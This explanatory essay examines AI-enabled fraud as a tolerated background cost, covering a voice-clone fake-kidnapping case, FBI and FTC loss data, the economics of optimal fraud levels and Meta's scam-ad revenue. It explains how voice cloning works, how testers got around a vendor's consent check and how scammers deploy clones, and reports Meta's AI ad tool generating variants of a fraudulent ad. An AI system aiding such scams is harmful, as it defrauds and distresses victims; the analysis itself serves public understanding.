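# Which AI-enabled harms societies quietly accept as background costs

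## What does it mean for a society to accept a harm as a background cost?

Some harms that artificial intelligence makes possible or easier recur year after year. Criminals imitate voices to defraud families, spammers fill inboxes and search results with machine-written text, and the software that ranks people's feeds steers some of them toward material that hurts them. Companies, police forces and legislators know about these harms and spend money to prevent them. The amount of a harm that remains despite this prevention, measured per user, payment, view or year, is its residual rate. A society tolerates a harm when people know about it and could reduce it, but it persists at roughly its present level because nobody accepts the tradeoffs needed to reduce it further. The residual rate then becomes a background cost, much like the shoplifting that everyone pays for in the price of groceries.

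*The Worst Day of My Life* (Del Mastro, 2026), written testimony to the US Senate's Aging Committee, describes a five-and-a-half-hour ordeal that began when Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call on 14 May 2026. A man said he had her daughter, and she heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologising. He said a cartel boss wanted $20,000 and that she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch. He stayed on the line while she drove between shops that send cash abroad. She sent $2,000 and then $500, and her husband joined her and sent $1,700. Some four hours in, the voice came back, and the couple sent their last $1,200. Someone in Mexico could collect the $5,400 as cash almost at once. The man then said he had released the daughter at the front of the store, but she wasn't there. Del Mastro phoned her and found her at work, and wrote that there was "nothing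 to be done about it but report it".

The obvious explanation is a voice clone, synthetic speech made from a recording of a particular person to imitate their voice, but this is still an inference. Del Mastro testified to what she heard, and the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, qualifies the claim that AI was used with "reportedly" (*Incident 1505*). In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, Arshad (2026) wrote in October that the police were investigating and that Del Mastro did not expect to recover the money. The article's remedy is for each family to agree on a code word in advance, which leaves prevention to the families scammers might call.

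### A test for quiet acceptance

Has American society accepted this? People use "accepted" for anything from active approval to plain fatigue, so the word needs a test. A harm is quietly accepted when all of the following hold:

1. It persists at a level that someone knows or could find out.
2. Someone could reduce it, at some cost.
3. No accountable body has openly chosen the level.
4. The losses fall on many people, each of whom carries a small part of the total.

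Researchers have a fair idea of how much money people lose to scams in general. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, 6% of respondents said that a scammer had tricked them personally out of money during 2025. Scaled to the population, the results imply 15.1 million victims and about $68 billion in losses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recorded $16 billion for the same year. The FTC figure is a reported loss, the money victims told an authority they had lost, while Gallup's is an estimated loss, which adjusts for victims who did not report. The gap is unsurprising because only 13% of victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement, although 79% told somebody, most often a bank.

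It is much less clear how much of this involved AI. Arshad, citing the full Gallup report, says 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Victims can't always tell when AI was used, so 12% may be low. It is also a share of scams, not of dollars, so multiplying it by $68 billion would not give a reliable dollar figure for scams involving AI.

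Could someone reduce the harm? Arshad recounts an assessment of six voice-cloning products that the US organisation Consumer Reports published in March 2025. With four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), the researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio and only had to tick a box declaring a legal right to the voice. Descript and Resemble AI, in the same market, had already taken precautions that made cloning without consent harder. At the payment stage, a one-day hold on first-time cash transfers abroad would have outlasted Del Mastro's phone call by many hours. It would also have delayed every honest customer sending emergency money to a relative, which is the kind of burden the test is meant to consider.

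The total of 15 million victims a year results from many separate decisions by phone carriers, banks, transfer companies, software firms and platforms about how much checking to do, and few of the people making those decisions see the total. It would be hard to find a statute, a regulator's target or a campaign promise that sets 15 million as the right number. Some fields have formal standards of tolerable risk, but nobody wrote one for this harm.

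The losses are also spread across many people. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, and half of the victims lost between $125 and $2,000. The mean was $5,578 because the worst losses ran into the tens of thousands. The Del Mastros' $5,400 is close to the mean but about eleven times the median. Someone who has lost $500 has little reason to hire a lawyer, and the millions of others in the same position have no obvious way to find each other.

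Even a small loss can cause hardship. Gallup cites a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of adults could not cover an unexpected bill of more than $500 from savings. Victimisation rates were similar across age groups but higher among people with lower incomes. Of the lower-income households that lost money, 58% called the hardship moderate or severe.

By this test, ordinary consumer scams in the United States look quietly accepted. The test describes what people with the power to reduce the harm have done so far and leaves open whether they were right. In the same survey, 82% of adults said the government does too little to prevent scams, and two-thirds called scams a major threat, so a harm can evidently be tolerated while most people object to it. Banks, carriers and platforms help set the level of harm along with government, and JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta were among the survey's funders.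 The harm can continue without anyone justifying its level, which would require showing that reducing it further would cost more than it saved, counting everyone's costs, or perhaps that the people who bear the losses had agreed to the arrangement.

A harm can also stop meeting the test without getting any smaller. If a legislature votes on the level of harm to allow, or a court hears a case about it, society is no longer accepting it quietly.

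### Making, selecting and blocking

"AI-enabled harm" runs together three jobs that AI does, and different people control each of them.

One job is making the harmful content, such as cloned voices, fake videos and spam articles, which has become very easy. Arshad cites tests by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio were enough to produce a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. The people who build and sell the tools are best placed to do something about it.

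AI also selects who sees the content, which may be entirely human work. A recommender system predicts how a user will respond to each item and uses the predictions to choose and order what the user sees. Similar software matches advertisements to audiences. Of the scams reported to Gallup, 12% began when the victim saw a post on social media. One woman in her thirties, who lost money through a fraudulent ad, told the interviewers she had assumed that Facebook vetted the ads it ran. Gallup's count of AI scams probably leaves out most such cases, because a victim who thinks about AI will think of a fake face or voice rather than the ranking software that put the ad on the screen.

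AI is also used to prevent harm. Banks, email providers and platforms decide what to block using classifiers, programs that estimate how likely it is that a payment, message or post is harmful. The people who configure these classifiers set the residual rate, the rate of harm that remains, more or less directly. They have to consider two kinds of error. A false positive is an innocent item that gets blocked, and a false negative is a harmful item that gets through.

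Arguments about AI and harm go wrong when people confuse the different jobs AI does. A company can truthfully announce that its AI blocked millions of scam ads in a quarter, even though its AI also chose who saw the ads that got through. A strict consent check on voice cloning would not stop an ad system from showing likely buyers a fake shop that a person typed up by hand.

### Why the level is rarely zero

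In September 2022 the payments writer Patrick McKenzie used ordinary business arithmetic to argue, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, that a level of fraud above zero is not necessarily a failure of will. The title has since become a stock phrase.

McKenzie uses the example of buying things with stolen card details, a crime that costs the world roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. In the United States, regulation moves the loss from the cardholder to the card issuer, apart from $50 that issuers almost always waive. The issuer claims the money back from the merchant's payment processor, which claims it back from the merchant. The merchant usually absorbs the loss as an ordinary business expense, like rent.

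Now suppose the merchant hires a Director of Fraud, who must propose an annual fraud target to the chief executive. A target of zero would make as little sense as a marketing budget of zero, because every check that stops thieves also drives away some honest buyers. Requiring customers to buy in person would stop most international fraud gangs, but it would also lose every customer who lives too far away to come in. Lesser checks involve a milder form of the same trade-off. Removing a field from a checkout form nearly always raises sales, and letting people buy without an account brings in more customers but also more fraud.

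How much fraud is worth tolerating depends on the business. A streaming service with a 90% margin loses very little when a thief gets a subscription, so it can approve nearly everyone. A shop that resells Apple hardware loses most of the price of a stolen laptop, so it may hold a first order until someone has spoken to the buyer. Clever checks also help. *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie's annotated reading of the essay from 2024, gives the example of Amazon, which makes customers retype the full card number when they add a new delivery address. A thief who has hijacked the account can see only the last four digits, so the check stops thieves nearly every time, while honest customers only have to do it once in a while.

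McKenzie credits this idea to Dan Davies, whose book *Lying for Money* describes fraud as "an equilibrium quantity". An economy has to check some things but cannot check everything, and how much it chooses to check determines how much fraud it gets.

Economists had a general version decades earlier. Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". Becker's answer was to write down everything that crime costs a society, including the cost of fighting it, and to look for the smallest total:

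L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

Here L is the total social loss and O is the number of offences. D is the net damage they do, which Becker defines as the harm to others minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, p is the probability that an offence ends in a conviction, and f is the size of the punishment. The factor b converts the punishment's cost to the offender into its cost to society. It is about zero for a fine, which only transfers money, and more than one for prison, because society also pays for the guards.

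A government controls p and f, and offences fall when either rises. If deterrence were the only aim, it could push p close to 1, set f above anything a criminal stood to gain, and cut crime almost at will. But C grows along with p, and unless the punishment is a fine the last term can grow as well. The simplest case shows where to stop. Take a fine of fixed size, so that b is zero and only p can move. The loss is smallest where

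(D′ + C_O) × (−O_p) = C_p

The subscripts mark rates of change, and D′ is the damage from one more offence. The left side is what society saves when a slightly higher conviction rate deters some offences, counting both the damage they would have done and the cost of dealing with them. The right side is the cost of raising the conviction rate. Past the point where the two sides are equal, preventing another offence costs more than the offence would have. Zero offences would be best only if prevention remained cheaper than crime down to the last offender, which is rarely the case.

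The argument that the best level of fraud is above zero is sound, but people read too much into it. It doesn't show that today's level is close to the best one, or that the best level stays the same. A rate of 6% of adults a year might still be far too high. When a convincing fake voice takes only three seconds of audio to make, more people will find fraud worth trying at the old odds of getting caught, while better detection software has the opposite effect. The amount of checking that made sense in 2020 therefore may not make sense in 2026.

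A deeper difficulty is deciding what goes into L. Becker presents crime as one of the activities that cause "external diseconomies", which economists now mostly call externalities, meaning costs that fall on people other than those whose decision causes them. A thief's decision to steal imposes such costs, and a decision about how much to check for thieves can too. McKenzie's example largely avoids this problem because the merchant who picks the checks on card purchases also pays for most of the fraud. Del Mastro's case was authorised payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making the payment (Britain calls it authorised push payment, or APP, fraud). The family lost the $5,400, and none of it had to be absorbed by the phone carrier, the transfer services or the maker of whatever software produced the voice. A Director of Fraud at any of those companies would be weighing the company's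 loss of customers against the loss of other people's savings.

Even Becker's D depends on choices about what to count. It subtracts criminals' gains from victims' harm, and not everyone would agree to subtract the gains of a man who threatens to sell a woman's daughter. Becker also acknowledges how much the available crime statistics leave out. Official estimates at the time valued a murder at the victim's lost earnings and assigned no value to the life itself.

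McKenzie thinks the acceptance of fraud stays quiet because no politician wants to be known for favouring benefits fraud. The largest example in the later commentary is American pandemic aid. In 2020 the US government sent out business loans and unemployment money with far weaker checks than usual. Setting up identity verification might have taken twelve weeks, and people needed paychecks in the first week. Estimates of the resulting fraud run from tens of billions of dollars to $200 billion. McKenzie thinks the decision was deliberate and correct, but that very few people in Congress would say publicly that they had meant it. If that is right, pandemic fraud is a borderline case under the test for quiet acceptance, because an accountable body chose the level of fraud but did not do so openly.

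### When to block a payment

Becker's trade-off concerns a whole society. An automated system makes a small version of this trade-off with every payment, and the mathematics of that version is short enough to do in full. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives a compact derivation.

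Let p now stand for the estimated probability that a particular payment is fraudulent. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If the system blocks the payment, it makes a mistake only when the payment was honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the payment through, it makes a mistake only when the payment was fraudulent, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

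(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore:

**block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the estimated probability of wrongdoing above which an automated system acts. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed fraud costs 400 and a wrongful block costs 10, the threshold is 10/410, or about 2.4%. The system should then stop payments that are 97% likely to be honest, because a missed fraud costs 40 times as much as a wrongful block. Elkan likewise observes that refusing a large card transaction can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate.

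In an invented example of how the rule affects totals, a payments firm handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The costs are again 400 and 10. The firm can skip screening, screen loosely or screen strictly.

| Policy | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of wrongful blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
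| Loose | 400 | 500 | 160,000 | 5,000 | 165,000 |
| Strict | 100 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 | 240,000 |

If the firm bears every cost, loose screening is best, even though it lets 400 frauds through. This is a small example of McKenzie's non-zero optimum. Strict screening would stop 300 more frauds but block 19,500 more honest payments. Only about 1.5% of the extra blocks would catch a fraud, below the 2.4% threshold at which they would be worth making.

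If the victims bear all the fraud losses, the firm's own costs are zero with no screening, 5,000 with loose screening and 200,000 with strict screening, so the firm does best with no screening, even though the criminals, the software and the payments haven't changed. The threshold rule gives the same answer. With C_FN at zero for the firm, the threshold is 10/10, or 100%, so the system should act only when fraud is certain, which it never will be. Meta's reported 95% threshold for banning advertisers is toward that end of the scale. Someone who counted only the victims' losses would choose strict screening and ignore the 20,000 annoyed customers. Any of the three policies can therefore be the best one, depending on whose costs are counted.

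The example slightly overstates the case for liability. A firm that bore only 3% of the fraud losses would prefer loose screening to none, because the first 600 frauds are cheap to catch. The table leaves out the staff and software that real screening needs. Real firms also worry about their reputation, so few would choose to do no screening. Moving a firm from loose to strict screening is much harder, because a missed fraud would have to cost it more than 650 before strict screening was the cheaper choice.

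The figure of 400 per victim covers only the money lost. Nearly three-quarters of the people in Gallup's survey whose household had lost money to a scam said it had damaged their mental health or wellbeing. If that distress and hardship are worth another 250 or so per victim, the strict policy becomes the cheapest one for society. But 10 per wrongful block may also be too low, for example when the blocked payment is somebody's rent. At 20, strict screening costs 440,000 and is worse than doing nothing. Reasonable people could defend either adjustment, and the "optimal" number of frauds moves between 100 and 400 depending on which they make.

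In Elkan's credit card example, a missed fraud costs the bank the full amount of the transaction "because the bank is liable". The cost in the formula therefore depends partly on the law. If lawmakers shift the liability, an equally accurate classifier will let through a different amount of fraud, which is the idea behind making banks reimburse scam victims.

McKenzie mostly welcomes private firms settling these trade-offs by their own cost-benefit calculations, and calls the resulting range of fraud levels broadly a good thing. Near the end of the essay, McKenzie makes an exception for cases like identity theft, where firms "can choose to spend other people's risk budgets", and accepts that regulation has substantial room to help there. Authorised payment fraud is much closer to that exception than to the stolen-card example on which McKenzie built the argument.

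## How much voice-clone and deepfake fraud is there, and is it growing?

Nobody knows how much money criminals take with cloned voices and deepfakes. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the closest thing to an official American figure, $893 million in losses reported in 2025 by people whose internet crime complaints mentioned AI. Most of that money went into fake investments, and very little was lost to calls like the one Del Mastro answered. Reported losses to fraud of every kind are growing by about a quarter a year, but they grew even faster in 2021 and 2022, before voice cloning became cheap and easy.

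### How software copies a voice

Most of the work of cloning a voice happens before anyone uploads a recording. A company trains a neural network on many hours of transcribed speech from many people, until the network can predict how a given sentence would sound in a given voice. Most of those speakers share much of what makes speech sound natural, such as where they breathe and how their pitch drops at the end of a statement, so the network only has to learn it once.

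Copying one particular person then takes four steps:

1. The user uploads a recording. A program called a speaker encoder reduces it to a list of numbers that describe the voice (its pitch, timbre and accent) and ignore the words. Some newer systems skip the list and treat the recording as the opening of a speech, which the network has to continue in the same voice.
2. The user types what the clone should say.
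3. The network predicts how strong the sound should be at each frequency from moment to moment, given the text and the voice.
4. A program called a vocoder turns that prediction into audio.

The software can already generate speech in a range of voices, so the recording only has to identify one of them. This is why McAfee's testers needed just three seconds of audio. A related method, voice conversion, requires no typing. The user talks into a microphone, and the software replaces their voice with the other person's while keeping the words and timing, so the "clone" can answer questions.

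Voice cloning has legitimate uses. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes researchers who wanted to simulate voice disorders for training and early clinical research. They used a commercial system to clone the voices of 12 speakers, six of whom had a disorder, from about a minute of speech each.

### What criminals do with the copy

In a family-emergency call, the cloned voice cries, apologises or begs for a few seconds before a person takes over to demand the money. The voice that Del Mastro took for her daughter's came on the line only twice in five and a half hours. Sobbing also hides flaws in the clone, and people don't expect a terrified relative to talk normally. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were also using altered "proof-of-life" media in fake kidnappings.

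A fake executive call targets an employee who can send a company's money. The FBI classifies it as business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Criminals use a chatbot to write an email in the chief executive's style, and they can use a cloned voice to make or back up the request by phone. This undermines a standard precaution against fake emails, which is to speak to the supposed sender. The precaution still works if the employee dials a number they already had.

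Investment scammers use synthetic media mainly to recruit victims. In a deepfake that may last only a minute, a celebrity or well-known chief executive appears to endorse an opportunity on social media or in a video call, and people who respond join what looks like an investment club. Over the following months, chat software helps the scammers keep up thousands of conversations, each worded differently. Victims see invented profits on a fake trading site, pay in more, and discover the fraud when they try to withdraw and the site demands taxes and fees.

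### Can people hear the difference?

People can detect voice clones a little, but probably not well enough to protect themselves. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that when listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same person, they thought the two voices belonged to one person about 80% of the time. When listeners had to say whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices only about 60% of the time.

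The 80% figure matters more for the family-emergency call, because a parent who picks up the phone wonders whether the caller is their daughter and has no particular reason to wonder whether the voice is synthetic. Not all of the other 20% are failures of the software, since people sometimes fail to match two genuine recordings of one person.

Other experiments gave somewhat different results. In the study behind Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, participants rated clones as realistic as human recordings. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people told real voices from AI ones significantly better than chance. These results can be reconciled because "significantly better than chance" means that guessing alone is unlikely to explain the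 score, and a score of 60% can pass that test if enough people take part.

In an earlier study by Mai, covered by Nautilus, fake speech fooled listeners about 27% of the time, in both English and Mandarin. Hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved their performance by less than 4%, and replaying the clips didn't help. Fakes have very likely got better since then, but the difference between Mai's 27% and the roughly 40% that Barrington and colleagues found is weak evidence of this, because the two experiments used different recordings and tasks.

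All of these listeners knew they were taking part in an experiment about voices. Someone who hears what sounds like their child crying on the phone has no such warning, so error rates are probably higher in real calls than in the laboratory.

Parents might still pay a fake ransom even if they were much better at recognizing cloned voices. The threshold rule for blocking payments also applies to a parent deciding whether to refuse a ransom demand. If the parent considers refusing a real kidnapper 1,000 times worse than paying a fake one, refusing makes sense only when the probability that the call is fake exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. No listener in these experiments could get near that level of certainty by ear. A call to the daughter at work provides it in a minute, which explains why the man on the phone worked so hard to keep Del Mastro on the line. The code word that Arshad recommends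 is another way to check whether the call is real.

### Safeguards in the products

Listeners might need less skill at spotting fakes if the companies selling voice-cloning software made it harder to copy people without their consent. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six products tested only required users to tick a box to confirm they had consent.

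Of the other two precautions, Descript's was much stronger. According to NBC Miami, Resemble AI required users to record the voice live instead of uploading a file, but the testers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which was hard to fake without using another company's product to generate it in the cloned voice.

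So the strictest company's safeguard depended partly on its most careless competitor. A scammer also has no reason to attack Descript's check when four other products have only a tick-box, or when free cloning software can run on a home computer. A consent check at one company annoys some honest customers and barely changes the number of frauds. A rule covering every seller would do more, but it would still miss the free software.

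### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893,346,472 (4.3%) of the losses.

The average AI-related loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. The difference comes mostly from the mix of crimes, so it does not show that AI makes a scam twice as profitable. Investment fraud, in which people lose large sums with or without AI, made up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of complaints overall. Without investment fraud, the average AI-related loss drops to about $14,500, against $13,100 for all complaints.

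The table shows the main types of scam, with extortion included because fake kidnappings may end up there.

| Type of scam | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Average loss | Share of all losses to this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | $34,000 | 0.9% |
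| Romance and confidence | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | $16,000 | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,000 | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | $13,000 | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,000 | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 | 2.4% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. The types of fraud the FBI lists add up to only about $799 million and 13,496 complaints, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Dollar losses are a poor measure of employment scams, in which fake applicants use altered voices in online job interviews, because the FBI thinks these impostors mostly want access to a company's computer network.

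The family-emergency call, the best-known form of voice-clone fraud, accounts for little of these losses. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, which the FBI describes as using cloned voices to imitate a relative in trouble. If each family lost as much as the Del Mastros, that would be fewer than a thousand families. Some fake kidnappings may be counted as extortion instead, but adding all AI-related extortion losses brings the total to only about $8 million, less than 1% of the AI-related losses.

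That amount is small relative to the publicity these calls get. The calls may still do a lot of harm, because many victims never file a complaint, and a dollar total leaves out the hours victims spend believing that a child is about to die. But a policy aimed only at cloned voices in family calls would address almost none of the reported AI-related losses.

### Is it growing?

The FBI's AI figures can't yet show whether voice-clone and deepfake fraud is growing, because 2025 was the first year the FBI recorded mentions of AI as a separate category.

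Data on fraud in general go back further. The FTC collects reports from the public and from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI, so adding the two agencies' totals would count many losses twice. The yearly figures below come from the FBI and from *The Rising Scam Economy*, the FTC's March 2026 testimony to Congress. The FTC's 2020 figure is calculated from its statement that losses have risen by nearly 430% since then.

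| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

Both series grew about fivefold in five years. Inflation explains only a small part of the growth, since American prices rose by about a quarter over the period.

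Very large losses drove most of the increase. The FTC attributes the trend largely to a sharp rise in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. In the FBI's data, complaints rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. According to the FTC's yearly report on older consumers (2025), reports of losses below $10,000 among people aged 60 and over rose by 39% between 2020 and 2024, while reports of losses above $100,000 rose by 351%, from 1,136 to 5,125. Those 5,125 reports made up 5% of the group's loss reports and 68% of the money it reported losing.

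A fivefold rise in reported losses could exaggerate the rise in fraud if people have become more willing to report it. The FTC cites research by two economists who found that making its reporting website easier to use substantially increased the number of reports. In 2024, the FTC received about as many fraud reports as in 2023, but the share of people who said they had lost money jumped from 27% to 38%. This could be because scams became more convincing or because fewer people who spotted a scam and lost nothing reported it. Still, changes in reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain why the number of reported six-figure losses grew four and a half times in four years.

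The timing suggests that AI wasn't the only cause of the rise. Losses reported to the FTC roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and easy voice cloning reached the general public only after that. Losses grew by about 80% from 2022 to 2025, when both were available. Something other than these tools must have driven the earlier growth, and it may well have continued.

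Cloned voices should matter most in impostor scams, in which criminals pretend to be a person or organisation the victim trusts. The FTC (2026) put reported losses to these scams at $3.5 billion in 2025, an increase of "nearly three times since 2020". Losses to fraud as a whole grew faster. Between 2024 and 2025, impostor scam losses rose by about $0.6 billion, while investment scam losses rose by about $2.2 billion, from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion. If AI is behind much of the recent increase in fraud losses, it is probably contributing more through investment scams than through impostor scams.

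### Correcting for victims who don't report

Researchers estimate total losses by dividing the reported amount by the share of losses they think people report. If victims report one dollar in ten, the true loss is ten times the reported one. Nobody has a good measurement of the reporting rate, so the estimates vary widely.

The FTC's upper estimate for 2024 is $195.9 billion. It relies on a study by Raval, who took nine companies that the FTC had prosecuted and checked how many of their known victims had complained. In cases with an average loss below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had done so. In cases with a higher average loss, 6.7% had. The FTC applied these rates to the losses in its database:

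- Losses under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion
- Losses of $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 = about $188 billion

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size dominate the total. The FTC therefore calculated a second, lower estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it.

The two results are consistent only if about $11.8 billion of the reported losses came from people who lost $10,000 or more. Dividing that by Raval's reporting rate of 0.067 gives $176 billion, so about 90% of the upper estimate comes from applying that rate to losses much larger than the ones Raval studied. The table repeats the FTC's method with different reporting rates for these large losses. The first and last rows are the FTC's own estimates.

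| Share of losses of $10,000 or more that victims report | Estimated total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.7% | $196 billion |
| 14% | $104 billion |
| 25% | $67 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 100% | $31 billion |

The July update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a shorter calculation to estimate 2025 losses at $148.2 billion. A 2017 survey by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US government's crime statistics agency, found that about 14% of financial fraud victims reported to law enforcement. The update therefore multiplies the FBI's $20.877 billion in reported losses by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14).

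The Consumer Federation calls this conservative, because some studies find reporting rates of only 4% to 5%. At 5%, the same calculation would give about $418 billion. Many of the 14% presumably reported to the local police but not to the FBI, which would make 7.1 too low. But the calculation treats 14%, a share of victims, as a share of dollars, so 7.1 is too high if people who lose more money are more likely to report it. The total also includes losses by businesses, and a survey of individuals doesn't measure how often businesses report fraud.

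Gallup's survey suggests that the share of losses reported is much larger than the share of victims who report. Only 13% of its victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement, but the FTC's $16 billion in reported losses is about 24% of the $68 billion that Gallup estimated for 2025. This is roughly what we would expect if people with bigger losses report more often. The 24% is also close to the 25% row in the table, though the years differ and a survey can easily miss the few people with the largest losses. On this evidence, about $70 billion a year is easier to defend than $150 billion or $196 billion, but it is still quite uncertain.

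None of these corrections shows whether fraud is growing. The Consumer Federation multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 in both years, so its estimate rose by the same 25.8% as the FBI's between 2024 and 2025. We can't tell from that increase whether more people were defrauded or more of them complained.

### How much of this is due to AI?

The Consumer Federation also multiplied the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 to estimate AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The multiplier adjusts for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved, which is probably the larger problem. A victim may suspect a cloned voice, but is unlikely to know whether a person or a program wrote the messages that won their trust. The FBI acknowledges this about investment scams in particular.

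The FBI's definition can also overcount. It treats a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake "AI trading robot" would therefore count even if the scammer used no AI. Such pitches are common enough that the FTC has sued several companies for falsely claiming that their AI would make customers money. Nobody has published a count of these false positives, but they could be numerous in the investment category, which accounts for most of the losses.

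Surveying people directly seems to find AI in a much higher share of scams. AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams in Gallup's survey, compared with 2.2% of complaints to the FBI. Some of that gap arises because the FBI also receives complaints about crimes that aren't scams. But even if all 22,364 AI-related complaints were among the 452,868 that the FBI classes as cyber-enabled fraud, they would make up only 4.9% of that category.

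Even if someone established that AI played a part in, say, a third of all scams, we still wouldn't know how much fraud it had caused. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. If a chat program takes over typing from one of those workers, the scam becomes AI-enabled, but the victim may lose the same amount they would have lost anyway. AI adds to the losses only when it helps the group reach people it would have missed or persuade people who would otherwise have refused.

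The FBI's data put a rough limit on the AI fraud that victims can recognize. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all of the $893 million was new that year and none of those frauds would have worked without AI, AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase, and both assumptions are far too generous. To explain all of it, AI would have to have caused nearly five times the losses that the FBI's category captured. That is possible, given how much AI fraud victims can't recognize, but no published figures establish it.

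More recent data haven't settled whether this fraud is growing. On 1 December 2026, *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) still cited the FBI's figure of 22,000 complaints from 2025. The FBI's next annual report should allow the first year-to-year comparison, but a rise in complaints that mention AI could simply mean that more people had heard of voice cloning.

This complicates the test for quiet acceptance, which depends on whether someone knows the level of a harm or could find it out. The level of scams in general is known to within a factor of about six, but nobody knows how much voice-clone and deepfake fraud there is. Measuring it better wouldn't be especially hard. The FBI could ask every complainant whether they heard a familiar voice or saw a familiar face, and investigators could examine a random sample of cases for signs of synthetic media. Until someone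 does that, an official who wanted to set a tolerable level of AI-enabled fraud would have no reliable number to use.

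## How does an advertising platform decide how many scams to let through?

Officials have no reliable count of AI-enabled fraud, but an advertising platform can estimate how many scam ads it shows and how much it earns from them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has made such estimates. Reuters reported on Meta's internal documents in a series of articles in November and December 2025, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The articles give an unusually detailed account of how a company decides how much fraud to let through. Meta's managers decided how certain the software had to be before it banned an advertiser, and how much revenue the company would give up to stop scams.

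In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed people 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta has about 3.56 billion daily users, according to Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), a lawsuit filed in May. That is around four of these ads per person per day. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them, or roughly an eighth of a cent per viewing.

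Meta also projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from a broader category that included scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents presented "a selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. He called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. The $16 billion is therefore best treated as a high estimate.

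### From a fraud score to someone's screen

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested Meta's checks in November 2025 with ads that offered a return of 10% a week. Most advertisers need only a user account, which requires a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number. Horwitz instead went through agencies that resell access to better-protected accounts, told them the ads would break Meta's rules, and paid $30 or less to set up each account. Meta's AI tool then offered ten new versions of the ads, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It suggested running every version and spending more on whichever did best. Horwitz declined and ran the originals, which began to go live within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen inquiries.

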